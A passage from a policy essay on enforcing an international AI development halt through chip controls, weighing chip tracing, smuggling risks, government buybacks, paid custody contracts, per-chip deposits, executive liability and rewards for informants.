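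People who lose their jobs in a halt would know how to install, repair and hide AI servers. Scher and colleagues note that governments paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War, and they propose tracking the employment of former AI researchers. They estimate that the main chip companies employ about a million people, and suggest monitoring those companies instead of individual workers. That would miss engineers who had been laid off. A shrinking company might also cut its compliance staff early because they bring in no revenue, and so lose the people who remember which customers behaved oddly.

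Chip sellers would lobby over what the treaty covers. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against a halt, and chip sellers would have at least as much at stake. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and MIRI's draft leaves the precise definition to an annex. The draft also leaves open the size of the production cap, the meaning of "approved applications" and the exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Nvidia's engineers designed the H20 to fall just under an American limit. They would read a treaty annex just as closely, and governments would need their advice to write it.

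The hardest problem for any halt is the chips that companies have already sold. Of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 100 fit inside a shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Someone deliberately hiding chips might conceal 10,000 or more.

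Small numbers of smuggled chips would matter more under a halt than they do now. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in about 12 days. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China from Taiwan held about 600 chips faster than the H100, which could probably reach the limit in less than two weeks.

To find such chips, governments would need sellers' past records more than their future help. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. They rate these records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful to a government searching for the smallest clusters in its own country. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything, but an appendix allows up to two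 years to find clusters of 16 to 100.

A seller gains nothing commercially by completing those records and might incriminate itself. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would help with chips whose owners have installed it, but few of the missing chips are likely to have it. Owners can also refuse firmware updates that add tracking, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

### Buying the chips, or paying sellers to guard them

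Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer owners cheap electricity if they moved their chips into monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes tax breaks or help with infrastructure for small owners such as universities and start-ups. These offers are aimed at people who already own chips, but governments could make similar ones to sellers.

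A government could reduce the temptation to sell illegally by buying unsold stock. If it paid the invented seller the ordinary price of $1.3bn, a smuggler would have to offer more than that. If the black market paid double, selling illegally would bring only $1.3bn more, and the punishment needed to deter it would fall from $28bn to $14bn. The government should pay only after its own inspectors have counted the chips and switched some on.

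Buying the million or so chips that nobody can trace would cost about $30bn at $30,000 each, less than a month of Nvidia's revenue. But much of the money would go to people who bought smuggled chips. Governments could offer less for chips without lawful paperwork, though if they offered too little, their owners would keep them hidden.

Paid custody does more for a company with no lawful sales left, because it gives the company an income to lose. Under a ban, governments could pay Nvidia and the server makers a yearly fee to store, service and account for the chips they had made, and stop paying if any disappeared. In the invented example, a contract worth $3bn a year for ten years would put $30bn at stake, slightly more than the largest punishment the test requires. The contract would also keep some of the engineers and compliance staff employed. Outsiders would still have to count the chips,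 because a company that loses its fee when chips go missing has good reason to overlook the loss.

### Charges, deposits and prison

A charge on each missing chip, modelled on Philip Morris International's payments for seized cigarettes, would work better under a halt with monitored sales than it would today. Registers updated every 90 days would show which chips had gone missing, and sellers would have the revenue to pay. The charge would work badly under a total ban, because a company without sales might not have the money. Charging a seller for chips it sold lawfully before the treaty would also be unfair.

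Governments could avoid the problem of companies too poor to pay by collecting the money first. Each buyer of a new chip would pay a deposit and get it back when inspectors certified the chip's destruction, a certificate that MIRI's draft already requires. In the alleged $103m deal for about 2,000 chips, the markup was about $26,500 a chip, so losing a $30,000 deposit on each would have more than cancelled the markup. Black-market prices would probably be higher under a halt, and the deposit would have to rise with them. A lawful buyer would lose only the use of the money for a few years.

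Under the kind of personal liability Germany introduced for exporters, an executive can still go to prison after the company has gone bankrupt. MIRI's draft would require countries to punish people who do forbidden research, but it leaves the punishment of illegal chip sellers to each government. A manager who fears prosecution for a sale in 2025 may delete records that governments want. An amnesty for past sales, in exchange for complete records handed over by a fixed date, would probably recover more chips than prosecution.

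### Rewards for informants

The draft would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report concealed chips. Governments could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them and would offer asylum to those in danger. Scher and colleagues do not propose paying them, because other countries might see it as "paying citizens to defect". That worry is reasonable for a scientist in a secret state laboratory, but much less so for a warehouse manager in Taipei or California who reports that his employer's chips are being diverted.

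Rewards would also encourage laid-off workers to report smuggling, since they would know where the machines went and many would need money. A reward of $5,000 for each chip recovered would pay $10m to someone whose report led to the recovery of 2,000 chips, and the government could fund it from the $60m in lost deposits. Informants might wait for a hidden stockpile to grow before reporting it, so the government should pay more per chip for early reports.
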